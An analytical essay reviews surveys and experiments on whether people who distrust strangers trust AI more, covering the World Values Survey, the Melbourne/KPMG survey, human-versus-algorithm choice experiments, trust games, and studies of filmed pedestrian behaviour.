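The World Values Survey's eighth wave is the largest survey to ask the same people about strangers and about AI. Flanders and Nungsari used the answers of 33,803 respondents who had called AI either good or bad for humanity, and trained a machine-learning model to predict that view from their other answers. Given one respondent with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable view, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

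The best predictor was whether a respondent thought that science and technology make the world better. Flanders and Nungsari also built ten models per country, each from a different split of the respondents. The science question was among the ten strongest predictors in at least half of the country's models in 20 of the 24 countries, far more than any other question.

The model also predicted a slightly more favourable view of AI among people who saw others as trustworthy, which is the opposite of what substitution predicts. This isn't strong evidence for a common disposition, because the effect is small and many of the survey answers are correlated, so the effect attributed to trust could come from education or openness to immigrants.

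The question was also about AI's effect on humanity, not trust in AI. A radiologist might rely on AI every day to read scans and still think it will do more harm than good. The survey is therefore evidence of whether distrustful people welcome AI, but not of whether they would take its advice over a neighbour's.

Two earlier studies that Flanders and Nungsari cite also found positive links. Schepman and Rodway (2023) found that people with more general trust had more positive attitudes to AI, while people who distrusted corporations had more negative ones. Chen and Wen (2021) found that public trust in AI was related to attitudes towards government and corporations. But Molina and Sundar (2024) found that distrust of humans can go with greater trust in AI to moderate online content. People may therefore trust AI in place of humans for particular jobs they think humans do unfairly, even if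 those who distrust humans don't have a better opinion of AI in general.

Hazra and Serra-Garcia's results suggest that trust in strangers may be the wrong thing to compare with trust in a chatbot. They compared their experiment with World Values Survey data and found that trust in the language model followed a different pattern from generalized trust, but closely matched the pattern of trust in traditional sources of information. This fits a view of chatbots as something like a newspaper or an encyclopaedia. It fits poorly with the idea that people turn to chatbots because they have given up on the press, since places and groups with little trust in older sources would then trust chatbots more.

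Tampere University surveyed 11,259 people in 12 countries in 2024. Its paper *Relatedness and positive attitudes drive trust in AI and its developers* (2026) reports that a positive attitude to AI and a sense of connectedness when using technology predicted trust in every country, while feeling competent with AI mattered only in some. The result for attitudes is nearly circular, because people who like AI can be expected to trust it. The result for connectedness may count against the idea that people trust AI mainly to make up for a lack of trust in others, since one might then expect those who felt less connected to trust it more. But someone can feel connected through technology without thinking that strangers are honest, and feeling at ease with a chatbot may itself contribute to that sense of connectedness.

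### Confidence in the people who govern AI

The stewardship hypothesis depends more on trust in whoever controls AI than on trust in strangers. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and concluded that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI. A patient may trust an AI system that reads her scan because she trusts the hospital that uses it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that healthcare was the most trusted application of AI in 42 of the 47 countries. This fits that account, but people may simply expect more benefit from a better diagnosis than from an automated job interview.

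The same survey provides the main statistical evidence for stewardship. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once, to compare four possible influences on trust in AI. In the results below, a larger number means a stronger relationship when the other influences are held constant.

| Influence on trust in AI | Strength |
|---|---|
| Confidence in AI's governance | 0.62 |
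| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 |

Confidence in governance means believing both that current laws and safeguards make AI safe and that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use AI in the public's interest. Together, the four influences accounted for 79% of the variation in trust.

That figure is unusually high for an opinion survey, perhaps partly because the questions overlap. The measure of trust in AI includes whether people think AI systems are safe and secure to use. A respondent who says that AI is safe will probably also say that the rules make it safe, whichever belief came first. People who tend to agree with any statement would also strengthen the relationship. Pooling answers from all 47 countries may have raised the figure too, because confidence in AI's developers varies widely between them. In emerging economies,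 84% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI well, compared with 64% in advanced economies.

In the same survey, 83% of people were not aware of any law or policy that applies to AI in their country, so most people's confidence in the safeguards can't rest on knowing what they are. It may come from a general faith in the authorities, as the stewardship hypothesis supposes, or equally from a tendency to assume that things will turn out well, which is closer to a common disposition. The model can't separate these two explanations because it doesn't include trust in strangers.

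Lucau and colleagues chose Denmark and Romania because the two countries differ greatly in AI use and trust in institutions. Danes should trust AI much more than Romanians if general confidence in institutions raised trust in AI, and much less if distrust of institutions raised it.

| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust parliament, spring 2026 | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system, spring 2026 | 90% | 45% |
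| Trust in AI, on a seven-point scale | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |
| Consider laws and safeguards for AI adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Confident in the government's use of AI | about 71% | about 43% |
| Positive view of robots and AI at work, 2024 | 86% | 55% |

Romanians trust AI slightly more, but the difference is close to the margin of error and could be due to the larger share of graduates in the Romanian panel. The two countries differ by 42 points in trust in parliament but hardly at all in trust in AI. This is evidence against any simple version of either hypothesis, though the countries differ in so many other ways that opposing influences could be cancelling each other out.

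Lucau and colleagues think trust in AI depends more on how people see the governance of AI than on their general trust in institutions. Their evidence is that more Romanians than Danes consider the safeguards adequate. But more Danes than Romanians are confident in the government's use of AI, and that gap is wider. The University of Melbourne and KPMG count both beliefs as confidence in governance, which they identify as the strongest influence on trust in AI, so the two parts of that influence differ in opposite directions between these countries.

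The last row of the table comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, and it reverses the order of the two countries. Danes may see robots at work as helpful because they expect their employers and unions to manage the change well, which would be stewardship. Or they may have been answering a question about jobs rather than about whether AI is reliable. Kiss and Rosa-García describe a similar discrepancy in a survey by Pham and colleagues (2025) of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in less complete democracies had a more positive attitude to AI overall, but their trust in "AI solutions" was no different.

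Whether Denmark or Romania ranks higher on trust in other people depends on the survey. Denmark usually comes near the top of international comparisons, but when an EU survey asked people in 2025 to rate their trust in others from 0 to 10, Romanians averaged 7.5 and Danes 5.7. Lucau and colleagues rightly decline to rank the countries on this measure, because the Danish series has a break in 2018, when its average was 5.5, down from 8.3 in 2013. Taking the 2025 figures at face value would change the comparison from weak support for substitution to weak support for a common disposition, even though the data on trust in AI would be the same.

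### Comparing the trends over time

The surveys can't show that Americans' growing use of chatbots is making up for the fall in their trust in each other. That trust had roughly levelled off before pollsters began asking regularly about trust in AI's answers, so it has fallen little, if at all, in the few years covered by both kinds of survey.

Nobody knows how much Americans trusted AI in 1984, when few of them had used anything that could be called AI, so there is no basis for saying that trust in AI rose as trust in people fell. The meaning of "AI" has also changed much faster than the meaning of "most people". A respondent who trusts chatbots more in 2026 than in 2023 may only have noticed that chatbots make fewer mistakes.

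A longer series might not have helped, because the effect would probably be small. Suppose that people who distrust others are ten points more likely to trust AI than people who don't, and that anyone who loses trust in others becomes as likely to trust AI as those who already distrusted them. A twelve-point fall in trust in people, about the size of the American decline between 1972 and 2018, would then raise trust in AI by 0.12 × 10, or 1.2 points. If people who trust others were instead ten points more likely to trust AI, the same fall would lower trust in AI by 1.2 points. A change between two polls of 1,000 people each has to reach about four points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Substitution would therefore be visible in national polls only if more than a third of the people who lost trust in others came to trust AI as a result.

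Trust in other people rose over two decades in Germany and Britain, and opinion of AI has recently improved in both countries while becoming less favorable in the United States. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people turned to AI mainly because they had lost trust in other people, though three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the changes in trust and in opinion of AI happened over different periods.

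Evidence about stewardship over time is just as limited. The University of Melbourne and KPMG compared their results in 17 countries with a survey they had run in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. People rated existing rules for AI at an average of 4.0 out of seven both times, although they saw more risk in AI than before. Because confidence in the rules changed so little, the comparison can't show whether trust in AI changes with it.

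A better test would follow the same people over time. In a panel that Pew surveyed in 2020 and again in 2025, 11% of 4,451 people, or about 490, went from trusting others to distrusting them. A pollster could repeat that design, ask about trust in AI each time, and compare the people who lost trust in others with those who kept it. With groups of that size, a difference of about five points would be distinguishable from sampling error. The true effect might have to be larger to be detected, because some people change their answers without a real change in trust.

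## Experiments in which people choose between a human and a machine

Following the same people for years could show whether those who lose trust in others come to trust AI more, but not whether one change caused the other. A woman who loses her job may become warier of strangers and also have more time to talk to a chatbot. Experimenters can rule out such explanations by assigning people to groups at random. If a random half of the participants read about a dishonest official and the rest read about an honest one, the two groups will be alike on average in age, income and temperament, so any difference in how often they then choose AI must come from the story or from chance.

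Many experiments randomise whether advice comes from a person or a machine, which shows how people respond to each. They don't randomise how much participants already trust other people, so if distrustful participants favour the machine, that is only a correlation. To show that distrust drives people to AI, researchers have to change participants' trust in other people experimentally.

### Aversion and appreciation

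Researchers compared human and machine advice well before ChatGPT. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Their participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person, particularly when they had little expertise.

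Both findings can be true because people judge machines differently depending on the task. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann write that consumers doubt algorithms most on tasks that seem subjective, but that these doubts are less and less justified. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) conclude from a review of earlier work that people will hand analytical tasks to an algorithm but are reluctant to hand over social ones, and are most averse to algorithms in moral matters.

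Aversion to algorithms remains strong when a decision carries serious risks. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, gave nationally representative samples in six countries ten scenarios, most of them involving such risks, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide. A strong majority chose the human in every country. Telling participants about the human's expertise raised that majority by only three percentage points.

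People say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones but are still swayed by them, and the kind of advice affects both their trust and the advice's influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants favoured human advisers particularly when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the best overall result even at some people's expense. They shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice especially when it was deontological, meaning it followed rules about what people may not do to others.

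The distrust also appeared in four earlier experiments with 2,604 people, in which Myers and Everett found a significant aversion to AI moral advisers (University of Kent, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*). Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future (University of Kent, *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*).

A good argument may persuade people no matter who makes it, which would explain why they follow advisers they say they don't trust. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff reports four studies in which advice from AI and from humans was about equally persuasive. In the last study, participants made a moral decision, received advice and decided again. Many changed their minds when the advice opposed their first choice, and those who found it helpful were more likely to. If AI advice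 persuades people through its arguments rather than its source, they could come to rely on it heavily without trusting AI more or other people less.

Some experimental results also conflict with the national surveys, in which people in poorer countries trust AI more. In research that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised in 2023, Indian participants had more faith in the abilities of human experts, while participants from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, had more faith in the abilities of AI advisers. Neither group showed much preference about whose advice to follow.

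### Distrustful people and AI moderators

Few experiments test whether the people who favour machines are the ones who distrust other people. Molina and Sundar's *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) tested this in content moderation, which means checking social media posts for harmful material.

Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes an experiment by Molina and Sundar. They told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a moderation system under development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw one of four posts, which the system had either flagged or left alone. They also learned whether AI, a human or both had made that decision. They then answered a questionnaire about their trust in AI, their tendency to distrust others, their politics and their experience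 with technology.

People who distrusted others tended to trust the AI's decisions more. Molina and Sundar explain this by a rule of thumb that distrustful people leaned towards, which is that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. Sundar thinks they saw the AI as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. In Molina and Sundar's account, "power users", who had a lot of experience with information technology, leaned towards another rule of thumb, that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. They trusted the AI less because they doubted that it could pick up the nuances of human language.

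This supports the substitution hypothesis at the level of individuals, but it doesn't establish cause. Molina and Sundar varied the posts and moderators, not how much participants distrusted people. They also asked about distrust after the demonstration, so participants annoyed by a moderator's decision might have described themselves as less trusting than they would have beforehand.

Politics could also explain part of the link. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, and Molina and Sundar suggest that this may be because they distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. Someone who suspects that a company's moderators dislike her opinions has a reason to prefer machine moderation, but that reason may not apply when she wants directions or a diagnosis.

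The power users' doubts may be out of date. The paper first appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT, when automated moderators were much worse at handling irony and slang than current language models are. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information more than those who said they knew hardly anything, though knowing about AI isn't quite the same as being a power user.

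### Fifty-five students and five advisers

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) make a stronger claim in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They propose a mechanism called "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other people rely on AI instead because it seems more neutral or competent.

In one study, 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university read 30 scenarios and chose a guide for each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students' average age was 19, and 45 of them were women. The scenarios included finding out when the light bulb was invented, wondering whether one is physically attractive, and wanting revenge on someone. Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%.

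Students mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for questions about other people. In nine mostly factual scenarios, they chose AI 74% of the time. Those nine account for about four-fifths of all the choices of AI, so students chose AI less than 10% of the time in the other 21 scenarios.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas trained models to predict each student's choice from background details and earlier ratings of trust. They examined the models for three scenarios in which AI was the most popular choice. In all three, the models predicted that students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. The researchers describe the models' performance as strong, with an average precision of 0.86 to 0.88.

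That score is much less impressive than it sounds. Average precision is high whenever most people make the choice that the model is trying to predict. If a share π of students chose AI, a model that ranked the students at random would score about π. The researchers' other figures allow an estimate of π. Let P be the share of the model's predictions of AI that were right, and R the share of AI choosers that it identified. The model's errors then add up to

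π[(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

In scenario 9, P was 0.867 and R was 0.764, so the expression in square brackets is 0.354. The model was wrong 28.6% of the time, which gives a π of about 0.81. The other two scenarios give almost the same π.

| Scenario | Chose AI (estimated) | Average precision | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 81% | 0.88 | 61% | 0.61 |
| 26 | 81% | 0.86 | 63% | 0.54 |
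| 9 | 81% | 0.87 | 71% | 0.63 |

Someone who predicted AI for every student would have been right about 81% of the time, more often than any of the models. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers had adjusted them to give extra weight to the less common choice. ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model can tell students who chose AI from those who didn't, avoids this problem. Guessing scores 0.5, these models scored 0.54 to 0.63, and Flanders and Nungsari's model scored 0.77. Only about eleven students in each scenario chose something other than AI, far too few to show how they differed from the others.

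Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also sorted the students into three groups by their choices across all 30 scenarios and built a model to predict who belonged to the group that chose AI most. This model did better, scoring 0.74, and members of that group again had less trust in priests, peers and adults. But they chose AI only 33% of the time, compared with 28% for all students.

Trust in priests, peers and adults also differs from generalized trust. A student may distrust priests because she isn't religious, and she is probably thinking of peers and adults she knows.

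Another difficulty is that each student had to pick one of five guides. A student who trusts adults will pick them more often and AI less often, even if she trusts AI as much as other students do. Lower trust in people would therefore go with more choices of AI even if it had no effect on trust in AI.

### Where AI ranks among people

Asking people to rate AI and other people separately avoids this difficulty. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) surveyed 289 people in China and 288 in the United States, aged 18 to 50. Participants gave AI and other people separate ratings from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 5 (very trustworthy).

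| Average trust | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| AI with a physical body, such as robots | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| AI without one, such as chatbots | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

In both countries, AI ranked below the people closest to participants and well above strangers. Among Americans, the gap between chatbots and ordinary friends was small enough to be due to chance.

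People who trusted strangers more also trusted AI slightly more, which weakly supports the common-disposition hypothesis. For AI without a body, the correlation was 0.15 in China and 0.18 in the United States, so the two kinds of trust share only 2% or 3% of their variation. Molina and Sundar found the opposite relationship for moderation.

A forced choice can mislead. In the American data, trust in strangers and trust in chatbots have a correlation of 0.18, so an American who rates strangers at 1 would on average rate chatbots at about 3.0, and one who rates strangers at 4 would rate chatbots at about 3.6. If they had to ask either a stranger or a chatbot, the first would choose the chatbot and the second the stranger. An experimenter who recorded only their choices would see the distrustful person turning to AI and miss that she trusts AI less than the other person does.

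Zhang and colleagues also asked participants whether other people had deceived them and how much it had affected them. On a longer questionnaire about trust in AI, those who reported more deception trusted AI slightly less in both countries, the opposite of what would be expected if bad experiences with people drove them to machines. On the single rating of AI without a body, the link appeared only in China. It disappeared there when the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, though they had that information for only about half of the Chinese sample. These results can't show cause either, because researchers can't randomly assign people a history of deception.

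### Games played for money

Unlike people who only give ratings, players in a trust game can lose money if they misjudge their partner. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave each player 100 points, which could later be exchanged for money. Players could send any number of points to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. A player who sends all 100 ends up with 150 if the AI returns half of the tripled amount, and with nothing if it returns nothing. Players gain by sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of the tripled amount. The researchers told players that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, so sending any was a real risk.

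Before the game, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with a chatbot for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced by far more capable ones. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike had a name, a human emoji and an informal style, varied its response speed, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

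Making an AI more humanlike should reduce people's trust in it if they turn to AI because it isn't a person, and increase their trust if they trust AI in the way they trust people. On average, neither happened. Players sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

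People did rate the humanlike version as more humanlike, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But they did not rate it as more intelligent or competent, which may be why they did not trust it more. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which conversational cues alone similarly did not guarantee trust in a chatbot that answered moral dilemmas.

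Opposite reactions in different countries may also cancel out in the average. Brazilian participants said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted one of the humanlike versions less. About 100 people in each country used each version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory. The participants chatted about food, and the results might differ for users who are frightened or lonely. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, though the paper states that the company had no role in the study's design.

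In *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, people played 50 rounds of a game with partners labelled as human or AI, some trustworthy and some not. They came to invest more in the trustworthy partners and less in the others. They adapted even when their partner changed every round, so they were forming a view of partners in general as well as of individuals.

A variation on this game could test the substitution hypothesis directly. Experimenters would randomly assign participants to play first with honest or dishonest human partners, then give everyone an AI partner. Participants who had been cheated should send the AI more than the others do if trust in AI replaces lost trust in people, but less if a common disposition underlies both kinds of trust.

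### Making people distrust the human

Some researchers have varied how much people distrust a particular human. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) first asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job at two companies, one where a human resources manager chose whom to hire and one where AI did. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 77% preferred the manager. They also thought they would have a better chance with the manager. One explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm."

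In the next experiment, 369 people chose whether a human or an AI would make decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. The researchers randomly varied what participants knew about the human. When participants knew that the human was biased in their favour, 37% chose the AI. The share was 63% when they knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, and 81% when they knew that the bias was against them.

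Because the researchers assigned the bias at random, the experiment shows that expecting unfair treatment from a person caused people to choose a machine. But a participant who was told that an admissions officer was prejudiced against her learned only about that officer, not about people in general. The researchers also told her that the AI showed no demographic preferences, so she didn't have to trust it to be fair. She couldn't ask for an unbiased officer, though she might have preferred one to the AI, as most people had preferred the manager in the first experiment.

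In the third experiment, Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Among those who imagined being looked down on, 41% wanted an AI to interview them for a new job, compared with 19% of those who imagined being respected. Most people in both groups wanted a human interviewer.

All of these choices were hypothetical. Chugunova and Luhan used real money and got a different result. Their participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. Each participant then learned what another had earned, and both chose whether an uninvolved human or an algorithm trained on people's decisions in an earlier study should divide the money between them. If they disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. In some versions, the decider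 could also see which painting each participant had chosen, which gave a human decider a possible reason to favour one of them.

More than 64% chose the algorithm, whether or not the human had a reason to be biased, so the possibility of bias doesn't explain the preference. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied when a human had decided, whatever the decision was. The results may differ from Claudy and colleagues' because this experiment used real money, or because a shared taste in paintings is a much weaker reason to fear bias than an officer's known prejudice.

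People may also choose a machine because being let down by one hurts less. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers carried the same risk of betrayal. Fear of betrayal made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human adviser, but they showed no such fear of the algorithm. Refusing the human adviser's help cut their later earnings by 20%. The results fit Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment.

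The threshold formula, p > L/(G + L), can include this fear as an addition to the loss, L. Suppose an investor would gain 20 by following an honest adviser and lose 20 by following a dishonest one. The threshold is 20/40, or 0.5. If betrayal by a person would feel as bad as losing another 10, the threshold rises to 30/50, or 0.6, for a human adviser but stays at 0.5 for an algorithm. An investor who puts the chance of honesty at 0.55 for both would follow the algorithm and refuse the human, even though she thinks they are equally likely to be honest.

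Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, comes closer to changing people's view of society as a whole. In seven experiments with 961 people in total, attributing inequality to external factors, such as circumstances beyond people's control, increased participants' preference for algorithmic decisions in healthcare, recruitment and other settings. Someone who blames the system for inequality may think the people who run it are unfair, which would fit substitution. But she may still trust strangers, and could even think better of the poor because she doesn't blame them for their poverty.

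None of these experiments lowered generalized trust and then measured trust in AI. Other experiments, in Sweden and several other countries, have lowered trust in strangers by having participants read about corrupt officials or poor institutions. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people from more corrupt countries showed a greater preference for algorithms, but that research only compared countries. An experiment could have the same participants read a story about corruption, answer the standard trust question and rate AI separately.

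If the story raised the share of people who trust AI from 50% to 53%, an experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Claudy and colleagues' second experiment had about 120 people in each group, enough to detect only much larger effects.

A story about corruption could also make AI more attractive without changing the reader's opinion of strangers, because a machine can't take a bribe. An experimenter could avoid this by leaving officials out and trying to raise trust instead, for example by telling half of the participants that people return lost wallets about twice as often as the public expects. If this made them trust strangers more, the substitution hypothesis predicts that they would trust AI less than the other half did.

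## Strangers in public places and the machines that replace dealings with them

People form much of their opinion of strangers through everyday dealings, such as passing them in the street, buying things from them and riding in their taxis. Machines such as self-checkout tills and driverless taxis are replacing some of these dealings. Whether this affects trust depends on what people got from them. Some may have shown people that they can rely on strangers, while others may have been routines that taught them nothing.

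### How strangers share a space

Simmel's *The Stranger* describes someone who comes today and stays tomorrow, like a foreign trader who settles in a town where he owns no land, rather than a passer-by. Because he has no family or faction there, people expect him to be objective, and some Italian cities recruited their judges from elsewhere for this reason. People also tell a stranger who will soon move on things that they hide from everyone close to them. In both cases, people trust the stranger because he is an outsider. A citizen who wanted a foreign judge distrusted the local ones, not people in general. The same may be true of someone who prefers an AI moderator to a human one.

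Simmel also noticed that people see strangers as examples of a type. In medieval Frankfurt, Christians paid a tax that varied with their wealth, but every Jew paid a fixed sum. People can similarly judge a taxi driver by what they have heard about taxi drivers.

The American sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote about passing encounters between strangers, used the term "civil inattention" for acknowledging other people and then leaving them alone. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (Hirschauer, 2005) recounts his example of two pedestrians who glance at each other from a distance, lower their eyes as they come closer, and look up again only as they pass. The glance must not invite conversation or show distrust or hatred. Time's *Sociology* describes another of Goffman's cases, in which an office visitor can't help overhearing his host's phone call, so he gazes out of the window or makes a show of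 lighting a cigarette.

Most of this is a skill that people use without thinking. The only trust involved is an absence of alarm. Hirschauer reads Goffman as saying that people show they are trustworthy by giving others no reason to notice them. This kind of trust involves a much weaker expectation of others than the standard trust question measures. For example, a woman can be confident that the man beside her in a lift won't attack her and still doubt that he would return her wallet.

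The routine also changes with the place. In *Commuters' eye contact with strangers in city and suburban train stations* (1978), Clark McCauley and colleagues had experimenters try to catch the eye of commuters boarding an express train and of commuters leaving it 20 minutes later, on morning trips into the city and evening trips out of it. According to Slate, 13% of passers-by were willing to make eye contact in Philadelphia, compared with 31% in the suburb of Bryn Mawr. McCauley and colleagues thought that people were adapting temporarily to a place with too many people, which would make eye contact a poor measure of how much they trust strangers.

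The psychologist Stanley Milgram had a similar explanation for "familiar strangers", people who see each other repeatedly but never speak. CityLab's *Now We Can Actually Count and Track the 'Familiar Strangers' in Our Lives* (2013) recounts how his students photographed people at a commuter station one morning, then came back the following week and asked people there which faces they recognised. About 90% recognised at least one, and the average was about four. According to WordDisk's *Milgram's 1972 experiment*, Milgram thought that recognising a face takes much less effort than dealing with a person, so people in a crowded city recognise each other but avoid interacting.

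Milgram therefore treated silence between strangers as a way of saving effort, not as distrust. In a film about city life, he discussed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and the choice city people face about whether to help. *The Psychological Interface between Individuals and the City* reports his conclusion that the causes lay "outside the person". But recognising someone may bring some trust, since Marquette's respondents trusted a familiar face from the neighbourhood far more than a stranger who started a conversation.

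In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, Jane Jacobs (1961) argues that people on a busy street come to trust each other through many small dealings, such as getting advice from the grocer or nodding to boys on a front step. Each is trivial, but together they let a person assume that others will support her if she steps in to stop a fight or protect a stranger. Jacobs thought a city district could succeed only if people felt safe among all the strangers on its streets, and that the people using a street provide this safety themselves through "a constant succession of eyes".

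Jane Jacobs's family left keys for visitors with Joe Cornacchia, who ran the delicatessen across the road and usually had about a dozen sets in a special drawer. She trusted him because he was responsible and considered it none of his business whom his customers let into their homes. Jacobs thought nobody in their right mind would leave a key with a formal service that asked for identification and sold insurance. She underestimated how willing people would be to rely on formal assurances. Many now let guests in with a door code from a rental company, which gives them no reason to get to know a local shopkeeper.

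As evidence, Jacobs compared two sides of a wide street in East Harlem whose residents had roughly the same incomes and were of the same races. On the old side, which was full of shops and people standing about, adults kept the children under control. Across the street, in a housing project, children sprayed water from a fire hydrant at passers-by and through open windows. Nobody dared to stop them, because nobody knew whose children they were or who would support an adult for scolding them. This is one observer's account of one street, and the project's residents may also have had less time to get to know each other.

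Jacobs did not think more contact was always better. In Baltimore, planners had turned a residential street into a small park without shops. Mothers who brought their children had to go into residents' houses to warm up or make a phone call. The residents became choosy about whom they let in, and snubbed mothers with a different income, colour or education. On Jacobs's account, a shop would have let these women deal with each other without becoming friends. A machine that replaces a shopkeeper might therefore remove more than a machine that replaces a friend's favour, because people who would never visit each other met at the shop.

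### Thirty years of film

Jacobs had no measurements, but William Whyte, another observer of American cities, and his assistants filmed pedestrians at four places in New York, Boston and Philadelphia in 1979 and 1980. Keith Hampton's team filmed the same places between 2008 and 2010. Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction*, used software to analyse 638 minutes of the old and new footage.

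The software tracked each pedestrian from frame to frame and calculated their speed. It counted people as lingering if they moved at less than half a metre per second for more than five seconds. Two people counted as a group if they stayed within 1.9 metres of each other for more than two seconds and either moved in similar directions or both stood still. If they had entered the scene alone at least five seconds earlier, the software recorded a meeting.

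Average walking speed rose 13%, from 1.25 to 1.41 metres per second. Salazar-Miranda and colleagues report a 15% increase, which better fits the median speeds. The share of people lingering fell from 43% to 26%, a drop of 17 percentage points, or about 40%, though the paper describes it both as a halving and as a 14% decline. The share of people who met someone after arriving fell from 5.5% to 2%, while the share walking alone hardly changed.

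People may have met less often mainly because they left sooner. The share of people still in view after 20 seconds fell by 60%, from 20% in the old films to 8% in the new ones, which is close to the 64% fall in meetings. Or they may have left sooner because they met less often, since someone who meets a friend usually stops to talk. The software couldn't distinguish friends from strangers, or chance meetings from planned ones.

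Hampton also co-wrote an earlier analysis of the same archive that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Change in the social life of urban public spaces*, Hampton, Goulet and Albanesius (2015) had people examine a frame from every 15 seconds of film and record who was alone, who was in a group, and who had stayed in the same area between frames.

| | Alone, 1979–80 | Alone, 2008–10 | Lingering, 1979–80 | Lingering, 2008–10 |
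|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chestnut Street, Philadelphia | 66% | 74% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Bryant Park, New York | 72% | 66% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Downtown Crossing, Boston | 69% | 53% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Metropolitan Museum steps, New York | 32% | 24% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

By this count, fewer people were alone at three of the four places, and more people lingered at three of the four. Lingering fell at Downtown Crossing in both analyses, and Hampton and colleagues suspect this was because some benches had been removed.

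The two analyses used different definitions of lingering, and the stricter one gives lower figures. But this doesn't explain why the trends differ, because Salazar-Miranda and colleagues still found a decline when they required people to stay slow for longer. The human coders are probably more reliable than the software on who was alone, because they could look for touching and talking and could check the film before and after each frame. At the museum steps, the software classed 48% of people as alone in both periods, twice the share that the coders found in 2010.

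The filming conditions differed too. The Bryant Park films date from April 1980 and December 2008, and people may walk faster in December. At Chestnut Street, the old film starts at 10:30 a.m. and the new one at 8:33 a.m., when more people are on their way to work. Faster walking is the best-supported result because it appeared at all four places, but the evidence that people there became less sociable is weak.

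The films also can't show any effect of AI, because Hampton's team shot the later ones when smartphones were still new and at least twelve years before ChatGPT. Between 3% and 10% of people in the later films were visibly using a mobile phone. At three of the four places, phone users were about three to five times as likely to linger as other people, so phones aren't a simple explanation for people hurrying away. In MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find*, Carlo Ratti, one of the researchers who used the software, suggests that people now arrange meetings by text instead of running into each other. The researchers also suggest that people may have moved from the pavement into coffee shops. If so, people may have as much company as before, though perhaps less of it with strangers.

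### Small talk, doors and phones

In June 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll found that 41% of Americans say they turn to their phone all or most of the time instead of talking to the people around them, and another 40% say they sometimes do. Yet 57% say they start a conversation with a stranger at least once a month, and 80% say hello to strangers in passing that often. People may overstate how friendly they are, but the same person can also read her phone on the train and chat in the queue for coffee.

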